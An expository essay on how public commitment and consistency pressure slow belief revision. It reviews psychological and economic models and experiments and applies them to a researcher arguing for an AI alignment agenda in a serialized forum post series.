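# Public commitment and belief revision: the pressure to stay consistent, and what it means for arguing an alignment agenda in public

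## Public and private commitment, and what it means to revise a belief

Social psychologists have long held that people who take a position, particularly in front of others, become slower to give it up. The claim matters wherever people argue in public for ideas they are still working out, as they do in AI safety research. Suppose a researcher is setting out a plan for making AI systems do what people intend, in a series of eight posts on a public forum. The day after the third post appears, a commenter points out that an assumption in the first one looks false. The five remaining posts all depend on that assumption. Her name is on the series, a few hundred people have read it, and some have praised it. She has to decide how much to lower her confidence in the plan, and whether to write the fourth post as she had meant to.

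Her three posts are commitments. A commitment is an act, such as writing or saying a judgment, that ties a person to a position. The idea goes back to *A Test of a Model for Commitment* (Kiesler and Sakumura, 1966), which defined commitment as the binding of an individual to behavioral acts. Kiesler and Sakumura paid people different sums to act in line with their existing beliefs, then gave everyone a strong argument for the other side. As they had predicted, the better-paid people resisted that argument less. On their account, an act binds less when a person has a large outside reason for doing it. *Commitment and Consistency* (Isenberg and Brauer, 2022) adds, from later work, that an act binds more when people take it actively, feel free to refuse it and cannot easily undo it. Posts that a researcher writes unprompted, for readers who will remember them, fit these conditions fairly well.

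A public commitment is one that other people can see and attribute to the person who made it. An anonymous post doesn't qualify, because nobody can hold its author to it. A private commitment is one that the person believes nobody else will see, such as a dated entry in a notebook. Isenberg and Brauer report that public commitments produce more compliance than private ones, which they attribute to greater accountability. But the research they review is mostly about getting people to follow through on requests and pledges, such as giving to charity or saving water. People can keep a promise to save water without overlooking a good argument, so this finding doesn't establish how public commitment affects beliefs.

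Belief revision means changing a belief, or one's confidence in it, in response to new evidence or argument. Consistency pressure is any inner or social force that pushes a person to keep to what they said or did before. It might come from discomfort at holding conflicting thoughts (cognitive dissonance) or from a wish to look consistent to others (impression management). The economists Falk and Zimmermann (2011) point out in *Preferences for Consistency* that this pressure requires a person to have already taken a stand or acted, because until then nobody can detect an inconsistency.

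The outcome to worry about is lock-in, which means holding a position, or working on it, for longer than the evidence warrants because one is already committed to it. People also persist because they have no better idea or because a grant pays for the work, but that isn't lock-in. A researcher who loses half her confidence in a plan might still be right to spend another year working on it, if the problem is important and the alternatives look worse. She would be locked in if she carried on only because she had already told everyone that the plan was good.

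Two better-known effects resemble this one. Anchoring is the pull of a number on a later estimate. In the classic experiment, which Falk and Zimmermann use to draw the contrast, a randomly generated number shifted people's guesses about how many African nations belonged to the United Nations. Nobody in that experiment had vouched for the number, whereas a commitment is the person's own earlier statement. The sunk-cost effect is the tendency to continue with something because of time or money already spent on it. It can arise without a public commitment, as after a year of unpublished work, and a public commitment can take little time or effort, as with one confident paragraph on a forum. An author halfway through a long series usually has both sunk costs and a public commitment, so it is hard to tell which is influencing them.

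### How far a belief should move

We can say that someone revised a belief too little only if we know roughly how much they should have revised it. The usual benchmark comes from Bayesian epistemology, which treats beliefs as coming in degrees and studies how those degrees should change with the evidence (*Bayesian Epistemology*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Bayes' rule gives the size of the change.

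Say the researcher was 70% confident that her plan was sound before she read the comment. Say also that an objection this serious is three times as likely to turn up if the plan is flawed: 60% of flawed plans would draw one, against 20% of sound plans. Now imagine 100 plans about which she would feel the same 70% confidence. Seventy are sound, and 14 of those draw a serious objection anyway. Thirty are flawed, and 18 of those draw one. So of the 32 plans that meet such an objection, 14 are sound, which is about 44%. Written as a formula:

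P(sound | objection) = (0.70 × 0.20) / (0.70 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.60) = 0.14 / 0.32 ≈ 0.44

Only the three-to-one ratio affects the answer, so 30% and 10% would give the same result as 60% and 20%. In odds, she starts at 7 to 3 in favor, the objection multiplies the second number by three, and she ends at 7 to 9.

If she stops at 60%, she has under-revised. She may not feel that she has, because she did give ground, and she could truthfully tell the commenter that the objection had lowered her confidence. But a fall from 70% to 60% is the correct response to an objection only about 1.6 times as likely under a flawed plan. She has treated a strong objection as a mild one. The error also accumulates over a series. If a second, independent objection of the same strength arrives after the fifth post, her confidence should drop to about 21%, while someone who discounts each objection as she did would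 still be at 49%. (The word "independent" is doing work in that sentence. A second commenter who repeats the first one's point has added little or nothing.)

Keeping a view can be as correct as revising it. Suppose the comment had said only that the plan might fail on much more capable systems. People could say that about almost any plan, and if they are equally likely to say it whether the plan is good or bad, she should stay at 70%. An objection that is 1.2 times as likely if the plan is flawed should take her to about 66%, a change that readers of her next post would probably never notice. Readers therefore can't easily tell whether an author barely moved because the objection was weak or because she has five more posts to write.

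In a real dispute, the researcher and her critic have to estimate the ratio themselves, and they can disagree in good faith about whether it is three or 1.2. Consistency pressure seems likely to affect that judgment, since she might rate the same objection as stronger if it were aimed at somebody else's plan. Single cases therefore rarely prove much. Experimenters address this by giving two groups the same evidence and randomly choosing which one commits first. If the committed group then changes its view less, commitment had an effect. This doesn't show that the group changed its view too little, because people with no commitment can overreact to an objection, in which case the committed group might be nearer the right answer.

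### Alignment agendas and the forums where researchers argue for them

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, uses a working definition of alignment research as the attempt to ensure that AI systems behave as intended. Researchers still mean different things by the term. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) traces much of the disagreement to what people are trying to align, and only part of it to the properties they want the result to have. This affects how much an author should revise, because some objections to a plan amount to "you are solving a different problem from mine", and those are little evidence about whether the plan would solve the problem it was meant to solve.

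An alignment agenda is a sustained research program built on a particular idea of how to make AI systems do what people intend. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, by Arb Research, describes one such agenda, debate. Its premise is that true claims are, in the limit, easier to argue for compellingly than false ones, so people could get trustworthy work out of AI debaters they don't trust. If that premise fails, much of the research built on it fails too. The review covers dozens of agendas but acknowledges that it mostly captures work developed enough for a paper. Earlier-stage ideas tend to appear on forums.

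The two forums that matter most for this are LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 as a site for discussing reasoning and decision-making, and it has a great deal of AI content. The LessWrong team launched the AI Alignment Forum in 2018 for researchers in the field, and every post there also appears automatically on LessWrong. According to the AI Alignment Forum's FAQ, some 50 to 100 members could post without review in 2021, while others had to submit their work or wait for a member to promote it. The founders called the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it has yet to settle on shared methods, and they preferred immediate publication and reader ratings to the slower process of journal publication. They vet members and submissions heavily and aim for a higher standard than LessWrong's, but a post need not report finished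 work. Their rule of thumb is that a thought worth raising with a colleague in the lab is suitable to post.

Authors with a long argument often publish it as a sequence, an ordered set of posts. LessWrong recommends sequences for making a larger point than one post can hold. In serialized posts like those in the opening example, the author releases one post at a time, and later posts build on earlier ones. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, has published this way. His *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) is the fifth essay in a series and begins by referring readers to a summary of the essays released so far.

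An upvote on LessWrong is supposed to mean "I want to see more of this", and votes from users with a high score, or karma, count for more. An author's karma is the sum of the scores on their posts and comments, so a series of posts leaves its author with a public record. Readers can also vote separately on whether they agree with a comment. The EA Forum, a sister site for the effective altruism movement that borrowed this feature, states that agreement votes don't affect karma. That should make it easier to concede a point, since readers can reward a useful comment without endorsing it. Some of the written norms should also help, including the advice to commenters to explain rather than persuade. However, authors with enough karma can delete comments on their own posts.

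In LessWrong's Annual Review, members nominate, criticize and vote on posts that are one to two years old. The delay is meant to give flaws time to surface, but it also means that an author writing a series will often have finished it before the early posts are reviewed.

Much of this argument takes place before anyone can run a decisive test. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, compare alignment with research on AI capabilities, where a team trains a model, scores it on a benchmark, adjusts the training and tries again. In alignment, the decisive test would be to deploy a powerful model and see whether it takes a misaligned action, which researchers cannot safely do. They instead study proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and must judge what the results imply. The paper is mainly about AI agents doing the research,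 but human researchers face the same difficulty.

Some agendas lack even proxies. Carlsmith calls work "conceptual research" when neither experiments nor formal proof can yet check it and people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing about it. Examples include the first papers on debate. Some of this work becomes testable later, as models improve. Carlsmith also regards a lot of alignment research as ordinary experimental science, about as easy to evaluate as biology, so this concern covers only part of the field, though probably the part most prone to lock-in. One reader replied to the essay that experiments are a social tool for getting rid of bad ideas, and that without them bad ideas can survive indefinitely. The reader offered no data, but the argument suggests why an author's willingness to revise would matter more here than in a field where the next experiment can show that an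 idea is wrong.

### Two questions for the evidence

Does committing to a position reduce later revision, and does it matter whether other people can see the commitment? These two questions are easy to confuse because the stubborn author people usually imagine has both written something down and has an audience.

Imagine three versions of the researcher, each 70% confident in the same plan. One has only thought about it, one has written her judgment in a notebook that she expects nobody to read, and one has posted it under her name. All three then meet the same objection. If the one with the notebook revises less than the one who only thought, commitment has reduced revision even without an audience. If the one who posted revises less still, publicity has reduced it further. A study that compares only posting with thinking cannot show whether the writing or the audience caused any difference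 it finds.

The answers lead to different advice. If the commitment comes mostly from writing a view down, an author gains little by keeping her drafts to herself, since she is already committed to what they say. If it comes mostly from having an audience, she could write as much as she liked in private and would need to be careful only about when she published. The comparison is harder to make outside the laboratory, because the three researchers would not meet the same objection. The commenter could find the flaw only because the first post was public.

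## Why people might stay consistent: four explanations and a formal model

Psychologists and economists have offered four main explanations of why a person who has taken a position might keep to it. Cognitive dissonance and self-perception describe processes in the person's own mind, so they should apply to the researcher with the notebook as well as to the one who posts. Impression management and reputation signaling depend on what other people will think of the person. A 2015 review article, *Distinguishing Intrapsychic From Interpersonal Motives in Psychological Theory and Research*, argues that psychologists sometimes confuse motives to maintain a state of mind with motives to get a reaction from other people, and that this confusion has weakened their theories.

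### Discomfort and self-observation

The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed dissonance theory in 1957 and explained it for general readers in *Cognitive Dissonance* (1962). He called two pieces of information dissonant when a person would not expect them to go together, such as standing in the rain and not getting wet. He compared the resulting state to hunger because it pushes people to relieve it, for example by changing their opinions or behavior.

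Festinger's example of a public statement is a lie. Someone who has told others something she doesn't believe can end the conflict by taking it back. If she can't, the main thing left to change is her private opinion, and Festinger expected that to move toward what she had said. He expected it to move further when she had little outside reason to lie, because a large payment, for example, would help justify the lie.

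The researcher with the series believed her first post when she wrote it, so she hasn't lied, and the conflict begins only when the comment arrives. She knows that she argued for the plan, and she now has a reason to think it is flawed. She can retract the post or decide that the comment is weaker than it looks. Publicity has an indirect role here, even in a theory about inner discomfort, because a correction at the top of a post won't make a few hundred readers forget the original, whereas she could cross out an entry in a notebook.

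Festinger concluded that people start to justify a decision only once they have made it and the outcome is clear. He described an experiment by Jon Jecker in which high school girls rated 12 hit records, chose one of two that they had rated as moderately attractive, and then rated all 12 again. Girls who received only the record they had chosen rated it higher relative to the rejected one than they had before. Girls who received both records showed no systematic change, and neither did girls who were still waiting to hear whether they would get both. Choosing a research plan is very different from choosing a pop record, but if the same holds for both, an author who is still choosing between two plans should be able to weigh them fairly.

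The theory changed over the next two decades. Greenwald and Ronis (1978), in *Twenty Years of Cognitive Dissonance*, observed that in recent versions people were protecting their self-esteem more than their logical consistency, a change so large that one might call the result a different theory. If inconsistency itself is uncomfortable, any serious objection to an old post should bother a forum author, but if the threat is to her self-esteem, she has much less to defend when she thinks of her early posts as rough guesses.

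Self-perception theory, an alternative developed by the psychologist Daryl Bem, explains consistency without discomfort. It holds that people infer their own attitudes from their past behavior, much as an outsider would. In a passage quoted by Greenwald (1975), Bem and McConnell limit this to cases where a person's internal cues are "weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable". An author whose ideas are still forming seems likely to meet that condition. A month after her first post, she may not remember that she was only 70% confident. But she still has the post, which argues for the plan and leaves out most of her doubts, and she may conclude from it that she was always fairly sure.

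Suppose rereading the post raises her confidence from 70% to 85%. The objection from the opening example should then bring her down to about 65%, rather than the 44% she would have reached from 70%. She gives the objection its full weight but still ends up far too confident, because she started from an inflated 85%.

Dissonance and self-perception theories both predict a real change of belief, with or without an audience. They differ on what happens when something reminds people of their original attitude. Dissonance theory predicts more change toward what they said, because the reminder sharpens the conflict. Self-perception theory predicts less, because the reminder gives people better evidence about what they think, so they rely less on their behavior. Greenwald examined why experiments meant to decide between the two theories had failed to do so. The difference matters to an author who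 keeps a record of her early doubts as a safeguard. The record should help if self-perception is at work, but if dissonance is, rereading the doubts could make her keener to explain them away.

### Appearances and reputation

Tedeschi, Schlenker and Bonoma proposed the impression management account in 1971 as a challenge to dissonance theory. Forsyth, Riess and Schlenker set out its claims in *Impression Management Concerns Governing Reactions to a Faulty Decision* (1977). People in an experiment, as in any other social setting, want to look normal, logical and consistent. So if they have acted against their beliefs, they report attitudes that fit what they did, whether or not they hold those attitudes. They do this only when the act appears to have been their own choice, because nobody expects them to account for something they were made to do. They also take more care to do this when the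 observer is attractive or powerful. A forum author meets the first condition because she chooses to write every post, and she may meet the second because her readers may include people who could hire or fund her.

In its simplest form, the impression-management account predicts no effect when nobody is watching, but its supporters have been more cautious. Forsyth and colleagues expected people who answered anonymously to conform less, but not to stop conforming. Schlenker, Leary and colleagues (1980), in *Self-Presentational Analysis of the Effects of Incentives on Attitude Change*, went further and defined self-presentation as a conscious or unconscious attempt to control one's image before real or imagined audiences. Including imagined audiences is plausible, since plenty of people rehearse arguments with absent critics, but it makes the theory harder to refute. The researcher with the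 notebook may be performing for imagined readers, so her stubbornness no longer counts as evidence against the theory.

Schlenker and colleagues also distinguished two ways people explain an embarrassing act. When people make an excuse, they play down their responsibility for the act. When they offer a justification, they accept responsibility but present the act as less bad than it looks. An author who replies that she wrote the first post in a hurry has made an excuse and can still drop the assumption. If she replies that the assumption was reasonable after all, she has justified it and now has a second public statement to stay consistent with.

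Reputation signaling comes from economics and overlaps with impression management, but it adds a reason for observers to care about consistency. A signal is an act that gives observers evidence of a hidden trait because people with the trait find the act easier to perform. Someone who knows the answer to a question will give the same answer every time without trying, while someone who is guessing may be tempted to repeat an earlier guess to pass for someone who knows. She can do this even while believing that the evidence has turned against that guess.

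| Explanation | What drives consistency | Does private belief change? | Should the effect survive when nobody is watching? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive dissonance | Discomfort at a conflict between what one said and what one now knows | Yes | Yes, though a public statement may be harder to take back |
| Self-perception | Inferring one's view from what one has said | Yes | Yes |
| Impression management | Wanting to look consistent to others | Not necessarily | Not in the simple version; partly, if people also perform for imagined audiences |
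| Reputation signaling | Observers treat consistency as a sign of ability | No | No, unless the person is also judging herself |

More than one of these explanations could be true of the same person. Forsyth and colleagues considered a combined account in which dissonance changes what people believe and impression management affects what they will admit to, but their experiment gave it no support. If belief doesn't change, as in the last row, the problem isn't strictly one of belief revision. An author could revise her beliefs perfectly in private and still write five more posts defending a plan she has come to doubt. This would mislead readers and keep her work tied to the plan.

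### A model of sticking to an answer

Falk and Zimmermann built a two-period model of reputation signaling. In each period a person says publicly whether the answer to a question is red or blue, and the right answer is the same both times. Some people are able and know the answer. The others receive a private hint before each reply. The hints are better than chance, and the second is at least as reliable as the first. Observers see both replies but not the hints, and they don't know whether the person is able.

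In the first period everybody gives an honest answer, because red and blue look equally good to observers. The difficulty comes when a less able person has said red and her next hint points to blue. She now thinks blue more likely, but able people never change their answer, so switching would give her away. She sticks with red if

α × β ≥ 1 − 2l

where

- α (alpha) is the share of able people in the population;
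- β (beta) is how much she cares about not being taken for a less able person, on a scale where giving the right answer is worth 1;
- l is the probability, given both hints, that her original answer is right.

If the first hint is right with probability p1 and the second with probability p2, Bayes' rule gives

l = p1(1 − p2) / [p1(1 − p2) + (1 − p1)p2]

The right side of the condition is what she gives up by sticking. She is right with probability 1 − l if she switches and l if she sticks, a difference of 1 − 2l. The left side is what she gains by sticking. If she switches, observers are certain she is one of the less able, which lowers her payoff by β. If she sticks, and everyone else in her position does too, observers learn nothing from her consistency. They still think she is less able with probability 1 − α, which lowers her payoff by β(1 − α), so she gains αβ compared with switching.

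If p1 = 0.6 and p2 = 0.8, the odds after the first hint are 3 to 2 in favor of red. The second hint is four times as likely if the answer is blue, which changes the odds to 3 to 8. So l is 3/11, or about 0.27, and αβ must be at least 0.45. If half the population is able, she will stick with red when looking able matters to her at least about 0.9 times as much as being right.

If the contrary hint is much stronger, with p2 = 0.95, the odds on red fall to 3 to 38, l drops to about 0.07, and the threshold rises to about 0.85. With the same population, to stick to her answer she now has to care roughly 1.7 times as much about her reputation as about the answer. The stronger the evidence against her position, the more she has to care about her reputation to resist it. But the threshold never goes above 1, so a person whose αβ is 1 or more will stick to her answer against any hint.

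A larger α also makes sticking more attractive, because when most people are thought to be able, someone who reveals that she isn't loses more standing. If the model is right, a forum whose readers assume that most authors are very capable would put more pressure on authors to be consistent.

Much in the model depends on how observers interpret a change of answer. When everyone sticks to their answer, observers never see a switch, so Falk and Zimmermann had to assume what observers would make of one. They assumed observers would take it as proof of weakness, arguing that able people, who know the answer, have the most to lose by abandoning it. If people care little enough about their reputation, the model also has an outcome in which everyone follows the evidence.

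The right answer also has to stay fixed, and observers have to know that it has. Falk and Zimmermann acknowledge that when circumstances have clearly changed, keeping an old view can look rigid or even stupid, which they suggest is why politicians who change position work so hard to explain what is different. An alignment researcher can do the same if a new experiment has come out since her first post, but this is harder if a commenter has found a mistake that was there from the start. Authors may therefore credit new developments for their changes of mind more often than is accurate.

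The observer in the model can also be the person herself. On this self-signaling reading, she wants to think of herself as able, but later she will remember what she said and not how good her hints were, because actions are easier to recall than private impressions. She therefore judges herself by whether she was consistent, so β is above zero even for the researcher with the notebook. In self-perception, too, people learn about themselves from their behavior, but here expecting to judge herself later also affects what she does now. A real audience would presumably add to β, which Falk and Zimmermann suggest may depend on the size and importance of the public.

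### Faking consistency in a letter-counting task

Falk and Zimmermann tested the central idea on 168 people, mostly students at the University of Bonn. Participants looked at a text of 1,966 letters for a minute and estimated how many times the letter "e" appeared in it, then did the same with a different text. Both texts contained 233 e's. Participants knew that the two counts were equal, but not what the number was, and they got no feedback between estimates. They could earn up to five euros for the accuracy of each estimate.

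Seventy-two people did only that task. Another 64, the "agents", knew that someone would be judging them. Each of 32 "principals" chose one of two agents for a further estimate, and the principal's pay depended on that estimate's accuracy. The chosen agent received ten euros. Principals saw only the size of the gap between each agent's first and second estimates.

Three-quarters of the principals chose the agent with the smaller gap between estimates. An agent whose estimates differed by five or less had about a 70% chance of being chosen, compared with 22% for one whose estimates differed by more than 31. The agents seem to have anticipated this, since their mean gap was 17.3, compared with 53.8 among people without a principal. About 70% of agents had a gap below 15, against 25% of the others, so the pattern doesn't depend on a few very large gaps.

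Among people with no principal, those with smaller gaps tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.43 between the size of the gap and of the errors. So principals had reason to prefer consistent agents. Among the agents, however, the correlation was not significantly different from zero. Once people had a reason to look consistent, poor estimators looked as consistent as good ones, so principals were choosing agents by a trait that was no longer much of a guide to accuracy.

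Falk and Zimmermann argue that dissonance alone can't explain the result, because people in both groups should find inconsistent estimates equally uncomfortable. That seems right about the difference between the groups, though dissonance could still have narrowed the gaps in both. A later version of the work, *Consistency as a Signal of Skills* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2017), again concludes that consistency is associated with skill and that people act consistently because others value it.

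The experiment is weaker evidence about resisting a good objection than it might appear, because nobody in it faced evidence clearly better than their own first guess, unlike people in the same economists' study of estimates of peas in a bowl. A second look at a similar text, for the same length of time, is about as informative as the first. In the model's terms, p1 equals p2, l is one half, and the threshold is zero, so even a slight concern for reputation is enough to make people stick, and the prize gave them a much stronger one. The result shows that people will stay consistent for an audience when they give up little by doing so.

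### Bold early claims, and when a change of mind looks good

Authors concerned about their reputation may also overstate their views at first. Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, modeled a manager who adjusts an investment over time and wants to look like a fast learner. Early on, the manager exaggerates what new information implies. Later, the manager becomes too conservative and is unwilling to change the investment when new information arrives.

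Li (2005), in *Mind Changes and the Design of Reporting Protocols*, explains why managers who want to look well informed make big moves at first but avoid them later. Observers judge managers by how much their choices move. At first, a big move away from the conventional view suggests that a manager has good information, and it doesn't reflect badly on the manager's earlier judgment because the manager had no part in forming that view. Later, the manager would be moving away from their own position, so a big move suggests earlier mistakes.

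Suppose the researcher is 70% confident but writes the first post in her series as if she were 90% confident, because a bold thesis gets more attention. The objection then brings her true confidence down to 44%. If she reports that honestly in her fourth post, her earlier exaggeration makes the drop look like 46 points, though her confidence fell by only 26.

Li also built a model in which changing one's mind can be a sign of ability. An expert gives an early report and then a final one, and afterwards everyone learns the truth. Able experts begin with better information, and in the case that matters here their information also improves faster. This gives them good reason to trust what they learn later and change their reports. Mediocre experts are more inclined to repeat themselves. Being right both times earns the best reputation and being wrong both times earns the worst, so an expert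 who repeats the first report risks the worst for a chance at the best. Experts whose later information is not much better give up less by repeating. The result holds when the decision depends heavily on how accurate the reports are. Asking only for a final report would remove the temptation to repeat, but it would also lose the early opinion.

In Falk and Zimmermann's model, weak experts change their answers and able ones stand firm, but in Li's the reverse can happen. Neither model contains a mistake. The results differ because Falk and Zimmermann assume that able people know the answer from the beginning and so have nothing to learn, while Li assumes that they learn faster than others. Models like these can show that a pattern of behavior follows from certain assumptions, and sometimes, as here, which assumption is responsible. They can't show whether, or how often, real people and their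 audiences fit those assumptions.

Li's assumption about ability seems more realistic for alignment research, since nobody proposing a new agenda knows how it will turn out. But in Li's model, experts who repeat a wrong answer are eventually exposed. Where researchers can't run the decisive test, an author who keeps defending a bad plan may never be shown to be wrong, which makes defending it a safer gamble. Both models also leave out the reasons people give for changing their minds. Forum readers can see whether a good argument changed an author's mind, and they may judge her by that.

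### A model in which the belief itself moves

In the signaling models people know what the evidence implies and act against it. The economist Yuzhao Yang models the other possibility in *An Axiomatic Model of Cognitive Dissonance*. A person makes a choice, then adjusts her beliefs so as to feel better about it, and then makes another choice using the adjusted beliefs. No audience is involved, and no new information needs to arrive. At the middle stage, she picks the belief μ that maximizes

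θ × U(μ) − D(μ, μ1)

Here μ1 is her original belief, and U(μ) is how good her past choice and what she will do next look together if μ is true. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It represents her reluctance to change her opinion for no reason. θ (theta), the "dissonance factor", sets how much she wants to feel better. If θ is zero, she keeps her original belief and behaves like a standard rational agent.

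Yang's example is a worker at a chemical plant who thinks a chemical there is equally likely to be safe or poisonous. Each period of work is worth 2 to him if the chemical is safe and −4 if it is poisonous, for an average of −1. During a recession his alternative is worth −4, so he takes the job. When the economy recovers, the alternative rises to 0, and he should quit if he still holds his original beliefs. He will stay if he has convinced himself that the chance of poison is below one in three.

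Whether he stays depends on θ. If he values both periods equally, a θ of 0.05 lowers his estimate of the danger from 50% to about 43%, and he quits. A θ of 0.1 lowers it to about 23%, and he stays. Doubling θ more than triples the distortion because a worker who will stay has two periods of exposure to feel better about. The researcher is in a similar position if she plans to write five more posts, because she wants to feel good about those as well as the three she has published.

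Yang contrasts this with self-signaling models, in which forgetful people learn about themselves from what they did. In a typical induced compliance experiment, researchers ask people to say or write something they don't believe, and nearly everyone agrees. A person therefore learns very little about herself from having agreed, yet people's opinions still move. This is a reasonable objection to self-signaling as an explanation of those experiments, but it applies less to forum authors, since most people never write an eight-post series.

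In the model, a person may also receive evidence between the two choices. Poor evidence can cause dissonance and leave her worse off than if she had heard nothing, while good evidence reduces the uncertainty that let her deceive herself. If that is right, fields where evidence is rarely conclusive are more exposed to the problem.

Yang's main theorem states the model as six conditions, or axioms, on people's choices. Five are standard for someone who plans ahead, and the sixth permits the kind of inconsistency that the plant worker shows. The model doesn't describe anyone whose choices break one of the six, so experimenters could reject it without measuring discomfort. So far, Yang has mainly shown that the model can reproduce findings that psychologists and economists already had, which is a weaker test than predicting new ones.

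Signaling and dissonance can look the same in print, because the author's fourth post defends the plan in both cases. An anonymous bet could distinguish them. If she is protecting her reputation, she should bet as the evidence implies, with her confidence at 44%. If she has changed her belief to match her posts, she will bet on the plan and expect to win.

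## Laboratory experiments on revising a stated judgment

That anonymous bet would be hard to arrange on a forum, but psychologists have been running simpler tests of commitment since the 1950s. In most of them, people give an answer, encounter information that contradicts it, and get a chance to change their minds. To interpret the results, we need to know who could see the first answer. We also need to know whether the contradicting information was right, which is easier to overlook.

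### Judging lines against a false majority

Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, took their task from the psychologist Solomon Asch. A participant says which of three lines is the same length as another line. This is easy, and Asch's participants averaged well under one error when they worked alone. But in the experiment, the other people in the room secretly work for the experimenter, and on two-thirds of the trials they all give the same wrong answer.

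Deutsch and Gerard tested 101 students at New York University. Each student made 36 judgments, 18 with the lines in view and 18 from memory, and the majority was wrong on 24 of them. Some students sat with three of the experimenters' confederates, and everyone answered aloud. Others sat behind partitions in groups of four real participants, answered by pressing a button, and watched lights that supposedly showed the other three's choices. An accomplice controlled the lights, and each participant believed that he was "Subject No. 3".

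Some groups of students wrote down their own answer before they learned what the others had chosen. One group used an erasable pad and wiped it after every trial, and the experimenters made it clear that nobody else would know what they had written. Other groups used a sheet of paper that they didn't sign and later threw away. The rest signed their sheets and knew they would hand them to the experimenter. The table gives the average number of times, out of 24, that students went along with the majority's wrong answer.

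| What students wrote on first | Behind partitions | Face to face |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.92 | 7.08 |
| Pad, wiped after each trial | 3.90 | (not tested) |
| Unsigned sheet, thrown away | 1.37 | 1.67 |
| Signed sheet, handed in | 1.38 | 2.52 |

Writing on a sheet of either kind removed most of the conformity. Behind the partitions, students who wrote nothing followed the wrong majority about a quarter of the time, compared with about 6% for those who wrote on a sheet.

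Signing the sheet, however, did not reduce conformity any further. Deutsch and Gerard had predicted that pressure from oneself and another person would be stronger than pressure from oneself alone, so the students who signed should have conformed least. Behind the partitions, signing made no difference. Face to face, the students who signed conformed more than those who didn't, and the difference appears to be statistically significant in the paper's tests. Deutsch and Gerard nevertheless treated the signed and unsigned sheets as having essentially the same effect.

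This is weaker evidence against an effect of publicity than it looks. Students with unsigned sheets made so few errors that signing could hardly have reduced them much further. The groups also had only 11 to 13 people each, and an experiment that small has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is very large, at least a little over one standard deviation. The only audience for the signed sheets was an experimenter whom the students had no particular reason to impress.

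In this experiment, the case that publicity mattered rests on the erasable pad. Students who used it conformed more than students with either sheet, and Deutsch and Gerard needed to explain why the pad had reduced conformity so much less than the unsigned sheet, when both were meant to be private. Their "hunch" was that the unsigned sheet had felt public. Students were leaving a lasting record in a psychology laboratory and may have thought that someone could see it, whereas those using the pad could be sure that nobody would.

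That is plausible, but Deutsch and Gerard don't report what these students expected to happen to their sheets. Students with a sheet could also see their earlier answers, while those with a pad could see only the current one. A lasting record might make people stick to their answers because they can see it themselves. Wiping the pad after every trial may also have made each answer feel provisional.

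The researcher with the notebook is in much the same position as the students with unsigned sheets, since her dated entry will still be there next month. If the hunch is right and she is confident that nobody will read the notebook, she should feel less pressure to stay consistent with it than with a post. She may feel almost as much pressure, though, if it was the permanence of the sheet that influenced the students.

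Even the pad reduced conformity behind the partitions, by about two errors compared with four and a half for the signed sheet, so a little under half of the signed sheet's effect appeared without any plausible audience. But this result is shaky. Deutsch and Gerard report it as significant at the 0.05 level in a one-tailed test, which looks only for a difference in the predicted direction, and a two-tailed test would double the p-value. They also suggest that the pad helped by stopping students from misremembering what they had first seen, which would be a benefit of keeping notes rather than an effect of consistency pressure.

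Commitment made the students in this experiment more accurate because it helped them resist a majority that was always wrong when it disagreed with them. Deutsch and Gerard drew the encouraging lesson that groups could use social pressure to help people stand by their own judgment.

The experiment can't show whether commitment brought the students closer to what the evidence, as they saw it, warranted. Suppose that people judging lines are right 99% of the time, make mistakes independently, and have only two lines to choose from. If you pick one and two other people pick the other, the odds are 99 to 1 that they are right. A student who took the situation at face value therefore had a strong case for giving way. The sheets helped because the experimenters had faked the other people's answers. Some students may have suspected this, or trusted their eyes more than the calculation allows, and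 for them the case for giving way would have been weaker.

Other people in the room can also push someone away from an earlier view. In another version of their experiment, Deutsch and Gerard seated 15 students behind partitions and told them that they were a group and that the most accurate groups would win theater tickets. None of them wrote anything down first. They followed the wrong majority 12.47 times on average, more than twice as often as comparable students who weren't competing as a group. Seven of the 15 mentioned feeling obligated to the others, which nobody in the comparison group did.

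So an audience might make a forum author stubborn or make her give in too easily, depending on what its members want from her. If her readers admire the plan, social pressure adds to the pressure to stay consistent. If the critical comment becomes more popular than the post, social pressure instead pushes her to concede, and she might abandon a sound plan.

Students who did the memory trials first, when it was harder to be sure of the answer, made an average of 5.71 errors over both series, compared with 4.12 for those who began with the lines in view. Deutsch and Gerard interpreted this to mean that people who had deferred to the others once found it easier to do so again. That would also be a form of consistency, but the students who began with the harder task may instead have lost confidence in their eyesight.

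### Opinions written for publication

Judging lines on a card is very different from forming opinions about policy or research. Carl Hovland, Enid Campbell and Timothy Brock published a more relevant experiment in 1957, which Cohen (1964) describes in *The Communication*. They presented people with one side of a controversial issue, without mentioning that the other side would follow. Half then wrote down their opinions for publication, and half wrote them anonymously. Everyone then received the case for the other side and gave an opinion again. The second case had less effect on the people who had written for publication.

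Everyone in this experiment wrote something, so the difference between the groups should come from the audience. This makes it a better test of publicity than any comparison in Deutsch and Gerard's design, where the pad differed from the sheets in more than one way. But without a group that wrote nothing, the experiment can't show what writing does by itself. Cohen fills that gap with another study, by Hovland and Mandell, in which people who gave their opinion on an anonymous questionnaire after the first side's arguments remained just as open to the second side's.

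These two studies suggest that the audience matters a lot and private writing very little, but the students with unsigned sheets resisted the majority as strongly as those who signed. One possible reason for the difference is that people filling in the anonymous questionnaire believed it was anonymous, while the students may not have believed this about their unsigned sheets. Another is that an opinion on a controversial issue reveals more about a person than a judgment about a line does, so people care more about who sees it. Cohen's account gives the direction of the result but not its size, so it doesn't show how much publicity matters.

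It also matters whether people thought that others would see their final opinions too. If they did, they may have been persuaded by the second side and not wanted to admit it. The experimenters' own explanation supports this possibility. They thought that a person who had gone on record would feel unable to change his views and still be regarded as consistent and honest by people he expected to meet again. That explains why somebody would keep stating the same opinion, even if he no longer believed it.

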